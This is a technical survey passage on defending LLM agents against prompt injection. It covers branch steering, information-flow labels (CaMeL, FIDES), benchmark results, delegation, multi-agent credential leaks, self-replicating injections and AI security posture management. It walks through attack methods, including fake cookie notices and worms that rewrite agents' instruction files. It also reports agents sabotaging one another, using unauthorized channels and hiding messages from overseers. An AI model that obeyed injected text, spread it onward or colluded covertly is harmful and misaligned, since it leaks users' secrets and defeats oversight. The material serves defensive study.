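An attacker can cause harm just by influencing which branch of a plan an agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear there. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Many of the plans included a step to close any cookie notice. In an attack they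 call branch steering, the researchers placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed the planned step and clicked through to the attacker's site.

A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it can't judge a click by its coordinates alone, because the effect depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, and devised attacks that exploit the limits of each. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) checks the requests that clicks send to websites, since these have names and arguments. Its system, COBRA, uses approved maps of a site to tell operations apart. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text and how to check values that never appear in a request.

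The guarantee about data also depends on the quality of the policies and labels. CaMeL's creators acknowledge that writing these and keeping them up to date is a burden. CaMeL can't express some sensible rules because it checks one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single call breaks that rule. Their extension translates the plan into a mathematical model and searches all its possible paths for a violation before any tool runs. If it finds one, the planner gets a description of the offending path and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

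### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo. The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 attacker goals, spread across four simulated settings. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attack cases. After each run, programs check the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal or both.

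Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, using an attack that names the agent's tools. They corrected the attack counts by hand because AgentDojo had counted some attacks that the policies blocked. The completion rates below are simple averages across the four settings.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, undefended | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 41.9% |
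| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50.0% |

Hiding data from the planner stopped most attacks, but stopping all of them required the label checks. The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but this holds only when the basic planner is under the same checks. FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's.

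The zero in the table is partly due to how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it provides little evidence of how often companies would label fields correctly.

Part of the lost work was unavoidable. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, including many of the banking tasks, which tell the agent to open a file and do what it says. FIDES blocks these on purpose. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or opening data it didn't need. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

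Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing these systems with an undefended agent is unfair, because in real use a person would have to approve that agent's consequential actions. They reran the systems with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and counted the tasks each could finish without any approval. An ordinary agent that needed permission for every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their new planner, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia sees each tool's policy and tracks the label on what it has read. Needing fewer approvals is a benefit because people often approve dangerous commands. The attack results add little, however, because the researchers assumed that whoever was asked would refuse anything malicious.

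CaMeL has had a broader test on recent models. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran CaMeL on each agent, with these results:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

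All the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. The drop in completed tasks was clearer on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks with no attacks. CaMeL lowered completion there by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better planners seem to cope better with planning without seeing tool results. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner must write code to handle results it can't see. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, and adding them would probably have lowered completion further. One of the researchers had helped to create CaMeL.

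GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero without any defence suggests that AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer useful for comparing the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that score as immunity, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in large trials. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found an older flaw in the benchmark. In some cases, the planted text replaces information that the task needs, such as the contents of the bill the agent has to pay. An agent cannot complete those tasks under any defence, so completion rates under attack understate what the better defences can do.

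CaMeL looks worse when tested on newly written attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that none of the selected original AgentDojo cases succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On new cases generated for the study, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which filters the text an agent reads, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of 40 cases, so the two defences may have differed by only two successful attacks. The difference in task completion is far too large to attribute to the small sample.

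Computer-use agents lose even more performance. Foerster and colleagues' version kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in ordinary applications. They counted a task as a success if any of several attempts succeeded, so a user who ran the agent once might see less.

Results are better when the plan doesn't depend on what the agent reads. In the WASP benchmark, an agent comments on or upvotes posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit while exposed to hostile text meant to divert it. Kolluri and colleagues found that this text diverted undefended agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Agents using Prudentia were never diverted, needed no human approval, and completed at least as many tasks as undefended agents.

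### Use in products

Information-flow control had reached developers by 2026, though only in experimental form. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The post describes an agent that sorts public bug reports, one of which contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a reply. Even if the model follows the instruction and reads the file, the file's private label then applies to everything in the agent's prompt, and the tool that posts public comments will not run. By default, the framework also hides the report from the main model and has a quarantined model summarise it.

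If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public by default, which leaves a hole in this defence. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. Reversing it would be safer, but would soon block most actions by an agent with many unlabelled tools.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental label checks to Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. The checks so far cover only some of the tools on GitHub's own MCP server, which labels issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If Dana's agent read a bug report from a public repository, the server would correctly label it as untrusted. But if a colleague copied that report into the company's private repository, the server would label it, and any instruction hidden in it, as trusted.

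## Securing systems of several agents

When researchers ran CaMeL on several cooperating agents, every attack that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another. Operators still have good reasons to use several agents, since a long job may overwhelm a single agent and a company may want to keep some data away from the agent that deals with the public. But agents that share a job have to exchange messages, and each message enters the receiving model's prompt as text, just as a stranger's bug report does.

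*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes communication between agents as typically trusted and unfiltered. Chhabra and colleagues cite tests in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and 100% to attacks that exploited their trust in another agent.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Testing each agent alone will therefore miss some of the danger.

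### Two agents that leak together

Suppose Dana's company splits the work on the login bug between two agents. The diagnosis agent can read the repository, the server logs and the settings file that holds the cloud credential. It has no internet access and can send messages only to the publishing agent. The publishing agent reads public bug reports and posts replies to them, but can't open the company's private files.

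Neither agent can leak the credential alone. The diagnosis agent has nowhere to send it, and the publishing agent can't read it.

A stranger then files a bug report saying that the fault depends on the server's settings and asking what they are. The publishing agent forwards the question. The diagnosis agent treats it as a request from a fellow agent, opens the settings file and replies with the contents, which the publishing agent posts publicly. Both agents stay within their permissions, so neither sandbox blocks anything.

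The company would miss this if it applied Meta's Agents Rule of Two to one agent at a time. The publishing agent processes untrustworthy inputs and communicates externally, while the diagnosis agent has access to private data. Together they have all three properties, even though neither starts with all of them, so the rule has to cover every group of agents that can exchange messages.

The company could look for such leaks by drawing an arrow from each file to the agents that can read it, and from each agent to the agents it can message and the places where it can publish. Here the arrows lead from the settings file to the diagnosis agent, then to the publishing agent, and finally to the public bug tracker. Any path from a secret to a public outlet is a possible leak, however many agents it passes through.

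*Prompt Infection* (2024) describes the same kind of theft through a longer chain of agents. One agent reads a hostile document, another retrieves internal documents, and a third, which can run code, sends them out.

### Identity and delegation

If both agents use Dana's account, the company's logs record everything they do under her name, and the company can't block one agent without blocking the other. CoSAI recommends giving each agent its own attested identity, a credential backed by a trusted part of the system. Other programs can then reject impostors, and the company can revoke each agent's access separately.

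Authenticating the sender would not have prevented the leak, because the publishing agent did send the question about the settings. Authentication doesn't show who influenced the sender.

Delegation happens when a person or an agent passes a task, and some authority to do it, to another agent. CoSAI points out that an agent can be perfectly sandboxed and still inherit all the authority of the agent that started it. Its rule that authority must never grow along the way applies to resources, actions and constraints alike. Suppose Dana gives the login bug to a coordinating agent, which passes part of the work to the diagnosis agent:

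| Who | Resources | Actions | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | All company repositories and server logs | Read, write, merge | None |
| Coordinating agent | Web-app repository and its logs | Read, write | Branch fix-login only, for one hour |
| Diagnosis agent | Login module and its logs | Read | Twenty minutes |

If A is the authority an agent holds and T is what the next task needs, the agent should pass on

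A′ = A ∩ T

The intersection can't contain anything outside A, so no chain of delegations can end with more authority than Dana started with. The code server has to check this for the whole chain, which is why CoSAI wants each credential to preserve its lineage.

Many services can't set such narrow limits. If the code server issues tokens only for whole repositories, it can't limit an agent to one branch. CoSAI says the request should then fail, because the alternative is to give the agent a broader token than it needs. A company that found this too disruptive could put a broker in front of the server to enforce the missing limit.

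Limiting the diagnosis agent's authority to the login module and its logs would have prevented the leak. But some faults depend on settings, and to diagnose those the agent needs the settings file. The company has to decide whose authority applies when one agent asks another for help. The diagnosis agent was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

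The strictest rule would allow the diagnosis agent to do only what both agents have permission to do. The diagnosis agent would then refuse to open the settings file for the publishing agent, but it would also refuse to read the server logs, so it would be of little use to the publishing agent. A practical system has to let some information through and control what the reply contains.

### Messages and shared storage

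A digital signature on a message shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the contents are true or safe to follow. So the message also needs a label recording where its contents came from and who may read them, like those CaMeL and FIDES use within one agent.

In the example, the settings file would carry a label that allows only Dana's team to read it. The diagnosis agent's reply would inherit the label, and the publishing agent's harness would refuse to post the reply publicly. This works even if an attacker controls both models, as long as the harnesses attach and check the labels. A signature that covers the label stops anyone from altering it in transit. But if the publishing agent's harness doesn't check labels, the protection ends when the message arrives.

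The company could also restrict the diagnosis agent to a fixed list of replies, such as "wrong setting", "expired certificate" and "cannot reproduce". The publishing agent would get less information, but no single reply could contain a credential.

Agents also communicate through shared storage, where a note may not record who wrote it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses risks that arise when agents share memory, databases or privileges, even if no individual agent has failed. If each agent has its own storage, agents must instead exchange information through messages, which the harness can sign, label or refuse.

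Agents' reading needs to be controlled as well as their writing. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies how hostile instructions spread between different agent programs through persistent files, concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing. File protection usually focuses on preventing changes, but this conclusion makes sense for agents because whatever they read goes into their prompts.

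Separation matters even more when the agents work for different people. *WeClawArena* (2026) is a set of tests for this situation. In one test, several users' agents discuss and vote on a trade using shared market data, but each must keep its owner's portfolio and strategy out of the discussion. The attacks include requests designed to extract that information.

### Who may contact whom

Breaking the link between the diagnosis and publishing agents would have prevented the leak, however persuasive the stranger was. Operators therefore have a strong reason to allow only the contacts that a job requires. It is harder to say which overall layout is safest.

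*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared three layouts. In a star, a central coordinator relays every message. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a mesh, any agent can contact any other. The researchers gave systems with each layout harmful tasks from a malicious user and measured how many they completed.

The safest layout differed between browser and coding tasks. With GPT-4o on browser tasks, the star completed 31% of the harmful tasks, the chain 16% and the mesh 7%, compared with 10% for a single agent. On coding tasks, the chain completed 42.5%, the mesh 20.6% and the star 17.5%. The mesh was the only layout safer than the single agent on browser tasks, but it also completed fewer legitimate tasks (81%, against 95–98% for the star and chain).

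Hagag and colleagues suggest that the results may depend on how much of the original request each agent sees. An agent that receives one small step may not detect that the whole job is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the tests.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the layout. Splitting the browser work between two specialists raised harmful completions from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every browser configuration and completed no harmful coding tasks. A company using the most resistant models has less to gain from changing the layout.

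These tests cover attacks by a malicious user, so they don't show which layout best contains a prompt injection. A mesh would have given the stranger who attacked the login agents more paths to the settings file, regardless of how it affected refusals. Hagag and colleagues recommend testing each system in its own setting. Their framework for running such experiments, *ORBIT* (2026), should make those tests easier to compare.

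### What MCP and A2A provide

MCP connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, even if different companies built them. Both protocols standardise communication and some of the login process. In their 2025 versions, they left most of the other defences to the operator:

| Defence | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | An optional login standard for servers reached over the web | Each agent publishes a card listing the login methods it accepts, and can sign the card |
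| Narrowing delegation | Servers must reject tokens meant for other services, and must not pass on a token they receive | No requirement that authority shrink at each step |
| Source-labelled messages | No required labels for origin or permitted readers | No required labels for origin or permitted readers |
| Separate storage | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol |
| Limits on contacts | The operator's software chooses which servers to connect | The operator chooses which agents to accept |
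| Supervision | Advises that a person should be able to refuse tool calls | A task can pause for a person's input or a further login |

MCP's token rules prevent a common form of confused deputy, in which a server uses a credential meant for one service to act on another. But the two login agents could follow either protocol perfectly and still publish the settings file. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes a hostile instruction travelling from an email assistant to a calendar agent over A2A, which delivers such messages as reliably as any others.

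### OWASP's list and MAESTRO

Operators deciding which of the missing defences to add can consult the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Several entries apply directly to groups of agents, including abuse of identity and privilege, insecure communication between agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next.

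The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers MAESTRO, a method for working out which threats apply to a particular system. It divides the system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the surrounding network of agents. The analyst looks for threats in each layer, then for threats that cross from one layer to another, and ranks them before choosing defences.

OWASP's list would prompt the company to examine how the two login agents communicate. MAESTRO starts with mapping the data and connections, which is more likely to reveal the path from the settings file to the bug tracker. The list takes much less time and would suit a first review. Neither blocks anything, so their value depends on what the company changes afterwards.

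Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe MAESTRO as a practical taxonomy of known threats in deployed systems. In their own paper, they try to anticipate threats that groups of agents make possible but few people have observed. This work is useful for research, but a company with limited time should probably start with the known threats.

### How an instruction can spread

A hijacked agent can leak data and also pass on the instruction that hijacked it. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so it needs a route to the next computer and a way to run when it arrives.

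Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had turned a package proxy into a shared message board. He also notes that OpenAI has released evidence that models will propagate self-replicating prompt injections, although nobody has seen one in the wild. An agent that reads such an injection on a shared channel may follow it, and the injection can tell the agent to post it again.

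*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's evidence for these injections came from simulations in which agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effect outside the simulated tools and plans to train future models against such copying. Outside commentators said companies should limit which agents can write files or send data out.

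People can also carry an instruction from one file to the next. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Copilot for Word follows instructions hidden in a source document and copies them into the new document. The instructions spread further when somebody uses that new document as a source. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, but two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix.

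A simple model shows when an instruction will keep spreading:

R = c × p

Here c is the number of other agents that each hijacked agent contacts, p is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the instruction, and R is the average number of agents that each hijacked agent hijacks. The spread tends to die out if R is below 1, but it can grow until no agents are left to hijack if R is above 1.

Take two invented values for p, with five contacts per agent:

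- If p is 0.1, R is 0.5. Starting with one hijacked agent, the instruction would reach an average of two agents in total, including the first.
- If p is 0.3, R is 1.5. The fifth round of contacts would add about 8 hijacked agents on average, and the tenth would add about 58.

With five contacts, R reaches the tipping point of 1 when p is 0.2. An operator who can't get p below 0.3 could cut contacts from five to three, which would lower R to 0.9.

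| Defence | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Allowing fewer contacts | Lowers c |
| Separating storage | Lowers c, because fewer agents read the same files |
| A supervisor that isolates suspicious agents | Lowers c, if it acts before they contact others |
| Source labels and fixed replies | Lower p, because less hostile text reaches the model as an instruction |
| Warnings and more resistant models | Lower p |
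| Authenticated identity | Keeps strangers out, but has little effect on a hijacked colleague |
| Narrower delegation | Mainly limits the damage each hijacked agent can do |

The model assumes that every agent has about the same number of contacts and that most of them are still unaffected. A coordinator that contacts fifty agents can spread an instruction widely even if the average R is low. The operator also has to count channels it never approved. OpenAI says its agents communicated through unauthorized channels.

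### Experiments with spreading instructions

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same model with measured values for p. The researchers ran OpenClaw agents with five language models on an isolated network and tried to infect them in 2,250 trials. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the agent's standing instructions, carried out its harmful action and passed itself on. This happened in 63% of trials overall, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Assuming five contacts per agent, the researchers estimated that R was between 2.00 and 4.20.

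Those estimates allow up to three attempts on each target. Only 22% of first attempts on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded, which would give an R of 1.1. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also expect slower spread in real use, where other messages compete for the agent's attention and people may notice a strange request. The results show that agents can pass an attack on, but the five contacts were an assumption, so the results don't predict the size of an actual outbreak.

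The researchers then tested defences on four of the models. Their strictest written warning, which told agents not to change their own instruction files at an outsider's request, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts, R would still be 1.85.

Restricting which commands an agent could run stopped all the harmful actions. But the attack changed the standing instructions in 75% of trials and spread to other agents in 70%, because agents could edit files and send messages without running a command. An operator who looked only for damage might think the defence had stopped the attack.

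OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the hostile text from spreading at all by confining changes to a temporary container, so the text never reached the instruction file the agent loads at startup. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could parse had this sandbox switched on. Of the 36 that were backups of users' own settings, 29 required authentication, but authentication doesn't protect against hostile messages from a trusted agent. Public files on GitHub may not represent OpenClaw's roughly 40,000 active installations, especially since only 14 of the files collected came from active deployments.

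A sandbox doesn't stop instructions from spreading between agents if it preserves the wrong files. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas and goals that agents pass on through ordinary conversation. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), each agent in the experiments had its own sandbox, but two files survived between sessions and went straight into the agent's prompt. One of them, which described the agent's personality, accounted for 88% of attempts to pass an instruction on, and 55% of those attempts infected the next agent, compared with about 17% for ordinary working files.

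In another test, the researchers passed each of four practical instructions, such as one to delete files, through a chain of 20 agents. Between agents, they erased everything except the personality file. All four instructions reached the end, and some had changed into versions that spread better than the originals. A filter that searches for the exact original text would miss these changed versions.

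The models' resistance varied with the setting. GPT-5.4 ignored one of these ideas in a shared coding project, but in the chain it was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own personality file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to.

Adding a one-paragraph warning about mind viruses to the prompt stopped nearly all of their spread between agents. Researchers tried more than 150 variants against Claude Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

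The warnings in *AgentWorm* were much less effective. *AgentWorm* tested different models, and the hostile text often ended up in the same file as the warning, where the agent gave both equal weight. Adding a warning takes little effort and is worth doing, but making the instruction files read-only is safer because it doesn't depend on which of two conflicting paragraphs the model follows.

Cleaning up infected agents may not be enough either. In Zhang, Wei and colleagues' simulations with five contacts per agent, 37% to 58% of agents stayed infected even when operators cleaned half of the infected ones every round. With one contact per agent and the same rate of cleaning, the infection died out. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports that a system can still collapse after defenders repair the original attacking agents, because the agents those attackers influenced keep spreading the harm. These influenced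 agents were next to the attackers in the network, so an operator should check an attacker's direct contacts first.

### The security tax

Agents that distrust every message may resist attacks but cooperate poorly. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated research laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and a robot engineer. After the agents started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious instruction that would destroy equipment if the engineer carried it out. They never sent it directly to the manager or the engineer, so it had to spread through other agents to reach the engineer.

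The study compared four defences. Passive safety instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages, and active ones also told them to counteract the spread of such messages. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent only refused the request, while in the active one it also warned the other agents. The remembered situations, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address, differed from the one in the test.

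For each defence and each of five OpenAI models, the researchers ran 36 simulations and counted how often the system avoided the malicious outcome. In a separate test of cooperation, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The averages were:

| Defence | Attacks avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
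| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the system more secure but greatly reduced cooperation. The trade-off was clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which avoided every attack with active safety instructions but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less cooperative, but it avoided fewer attacks with safety instructions than without them, though 36 simulations per condition leave a fair amount of room for chance.

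The vaccines improved security without measurably reducing cooperation, so the "tax" in the title applies only to some defences. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* uses the term more broadly, for a trade-off in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce both harm and efficiency, but the vaccine results don't fit that pattern.

Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of cooperation, because compliant agents can still work badly together. They also tested only one laboratory, one type of attack and simple defences, and all five models date from 2024. The percentages may not apply to current models, but the method is worth copying. A company that adds a warning to its agents' prompts should check whether they still accept unusual but legitimate requests from one another.

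### Supervising agents and hidden channels

An operator can add a supervisor that watches the other agents' messages. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes two such supervisors. GUARDIAN records who contacts whom over time and flags suspicious patterns, such as signs of collusion. Safeguard checks messages and tool calls as they happen and blocks those that would leak information.

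A supervisor may help even when nobody is attacking. IBTimes UK reports on an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents received conflicting instructions for a shared coding project, and none knew about the others. They escalated to what Anthropic called sabotage, though some later negotiated truces. A supervising program with access to all three sets of instructions might have detected the conflict before the agents started.

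If the supervisor is a language model, it reads the same hostile text as the agents it supervises, and an attacker may be able to hijack it too. The safest supervisor would be able to pause work and call a person, but not approve new access or run commands. If hijacked, it could miss an attack or interrupt useful work, but it couldn't carry out the attack itself.

Agents that cooperate secretly are a harder problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe two agents on a public message board whose posts look innocent to an overseer but contain hidden messages, a technique called steganography. They warn that such coordination can be indistinguishable from normal conversation, even to an overseer who sees every message. Agents may also communicate indirectly, for example through a pattern of changes to a shared file, much like Lampson's covert channels.

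Given these possibilities, clean message logs are weak evidence that two agents did not communicate secretly. The possibilities don't show that agents in ordinary use are colluding, however. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe many of the threats they discuss as possible in principle but not yet widely observed.

Restricting what agents can say reduces the capacity of a hidden channel but does not close it. If the diagnosis agent must choose from eight standard replies, its choice can carry at most three bits of information per reply. Sending a 256-bit key would take at least 86 replies, so a limit of ten replies per task would stop the agent from sending the whole key through its choices. It could still encode more in the timing of its replies unless the harness released them on a fixed schedule. The agent could not send the key at all if it never had access to it.

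## AI security posture management

The diagnosis agent could leak the cloud credential only because somebody had left it in a settings file that the agent could read. A company with hundreds of agents probably has many credentials left in files that agents can read, most of them forgotten. AI-SPM products look for them.

*Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a framework for testing AI on security posture management, describes the practice as the continuous assessment of an organisation's defences. The assessment covers identities, cloud settings, data, software flaws, outside services and legal compliance. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) applies the same idea to models, agents and the data and tools they use.

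### A disputed definition

Vendors disagree about whether AI-SPM includes monitoring an agent or intervening while it runs. Acalvio calls AI-SPM a preventive control that reduces exposure and doesn't watch for attackers. CrowdStrike's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM) Explained* lists runtime detection as a key component. *AI Agent Posture Management* (Patel, 2026) goes further by including human approval for high-risk decisions and switches that shut an agent down. According to Kovrr's *AI Security Posture Management* (2026), the term came into use before it was defined, so its scope varies by vendor.

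Vendors' definitions of AI-SPM can favor their own products. Acalvio, which offers decoys that detect attackers at runtime, defines AI-SPM narrowly enough to exclude what its product does.

The products differ in the same way. Microsoft sells AI-SPM as part of its cloud posture management. *Control 1.24*, an unofficial guide to Microsoft's tools for financial firms, lists runtime protection as a separate paid plan. The product described in Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* is broader and can block data theft in progress through a linked detection tool.

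The narrow definition is more practical for buyers because a product with an excellent inventory may be poor at blocking harmful tool calls, so the two abilities need separate tests.

AI-SPM grew out of two older kinds of product. Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks the settings of rented servers, storage and networks. Data security posture management (DSPM) finds sensitive data and works out who can read it. Suppose a company has an AI support agent on its public website. CSPM could confirm that the customer database refuses connections from the internet, and DSPM could report that the database holds home addresses. AI-SPM should also report that any stranger can talk to an agent that can read the database.

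ARMO, a security vendor, argues that the older products assume software behaves predictably once configured correctly, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on the prompts, data and tools it encounters. ARMO also complains that most AI-SPM dashboards are cloud posture management with an AI label. That may be less of a fault than it sounds, because the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks.

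### Finding agents and models

A tool can search for AI systems in four main places, each with its own blind spots.

| Where the tool looks | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts | Models and agents built on supported services | Unsupported services, agents on laptops |
| Network logs | Connections to known AI services | Which program connected, models that run locally, laptops away from the company network |
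| Code and container images | AI libraries and risky cloud settings | Programs that nobody saved in a company repository |
| Devices | Installed products, running programs, settings files | Short-lived scripts, agents inside virtual machines |

Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes searches of cloud accounts, container images and the files that define a company's cloud setup. For network logs, Microsoft uses a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and can't discover any that aren't in it.

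Agents are harder to detect on devices. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared two agents on a Windows computer. Claude Code left evidence in all six places examined, including its installed files, settings folders and history. A home-made agent, a short Python script, left evidence in only two places, through its connection to a model provider and the commands it was running in a shell. The only trace of such a script in the list of installed software is Python itself.

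Behaviour alone can't identify such an agent, because ordinary programs also run commands while connected to a remote server. Canale and Soulis made "behavioural twins" of three test agents by connecting the same scripts to services unrelated to AI. Two simple behavioural rules flagged all three twins. The researchers' tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It flagged none of nine harmless programs, and with ordinary user rights it detected each of 12 test agents in at least three of five runs.

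These results probably overstate how well the tool works. Each agent was already running when the scans began, all the tests ran on one workstation, and the researchers had corrected two of the tool's rules after seeing earlier results from the same test. In three harder cases, Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same computer, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay server. Fifteen of 40 scans detected an agent that connected only intermittently.

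Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. A script that runs for five minutes a day at a random time has a 5 in 60 chance of being active during a scan. Over 20 working days, the chance that at least one scan coincides with it is

1 − (11/12)²⁰ ≈ 82%

If the script starts at the same minute every day, though, the scans may coincide with it every time or never. Continuous logging of new programs and connections would solve this, but the company would have to collect and store much more data.

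Microsoft's security software for devices also looks for local agents. According to Canale and Soulis, the software works from a list of known products, so it doesn't cover home-made scripts.

Companies keep finding agents they didn't know about. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 68% of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed were still confident they could monitor their agents. In a different survey, reported in IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*, only 23% claimed full visibility. Security vendors were behind both surveys, and the answers seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. The reports of unknown agents are better evidence than the respondents' confidence, because respondents had actually found those agents.

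### Inventories and bills of materials

Once a tool has found an agent, it needs a record that somebody can act on. For the support agent, the record might be:

```
agent:     website support agent
owner:     customer support team
purpose:   answer questions about orders
open to:   anyone on the internet
runs as:   shared account, also used by billing and reporting
tools:     order lookup, help articles
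can read:  customer database
```

The "runs as" line is often a problem. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey of 228 professionals in which 43% said their organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 36% said theirs gave agents their own identities. Some used both. Sharing an account causes the same trouble as letting both login agents use Dana's account.

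A bill of materials records what a system is made from. Software companies already use one to check whether a product contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what a bill of materials for AI should contain in addition to the usual software entries. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists seven groups of information: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and France's cyber security agency expects it to change (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

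A bill of materials for an agent needs more entries than one for a model. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that recording an MCP server's name and version is not enough, because the tools it offers, their descriptions and the inputs they accept all affect what the agent does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would also list standing instructions, the starting contents of memory and each server's permissions. The proposal is still a concept, with no agreed standard or working tool.

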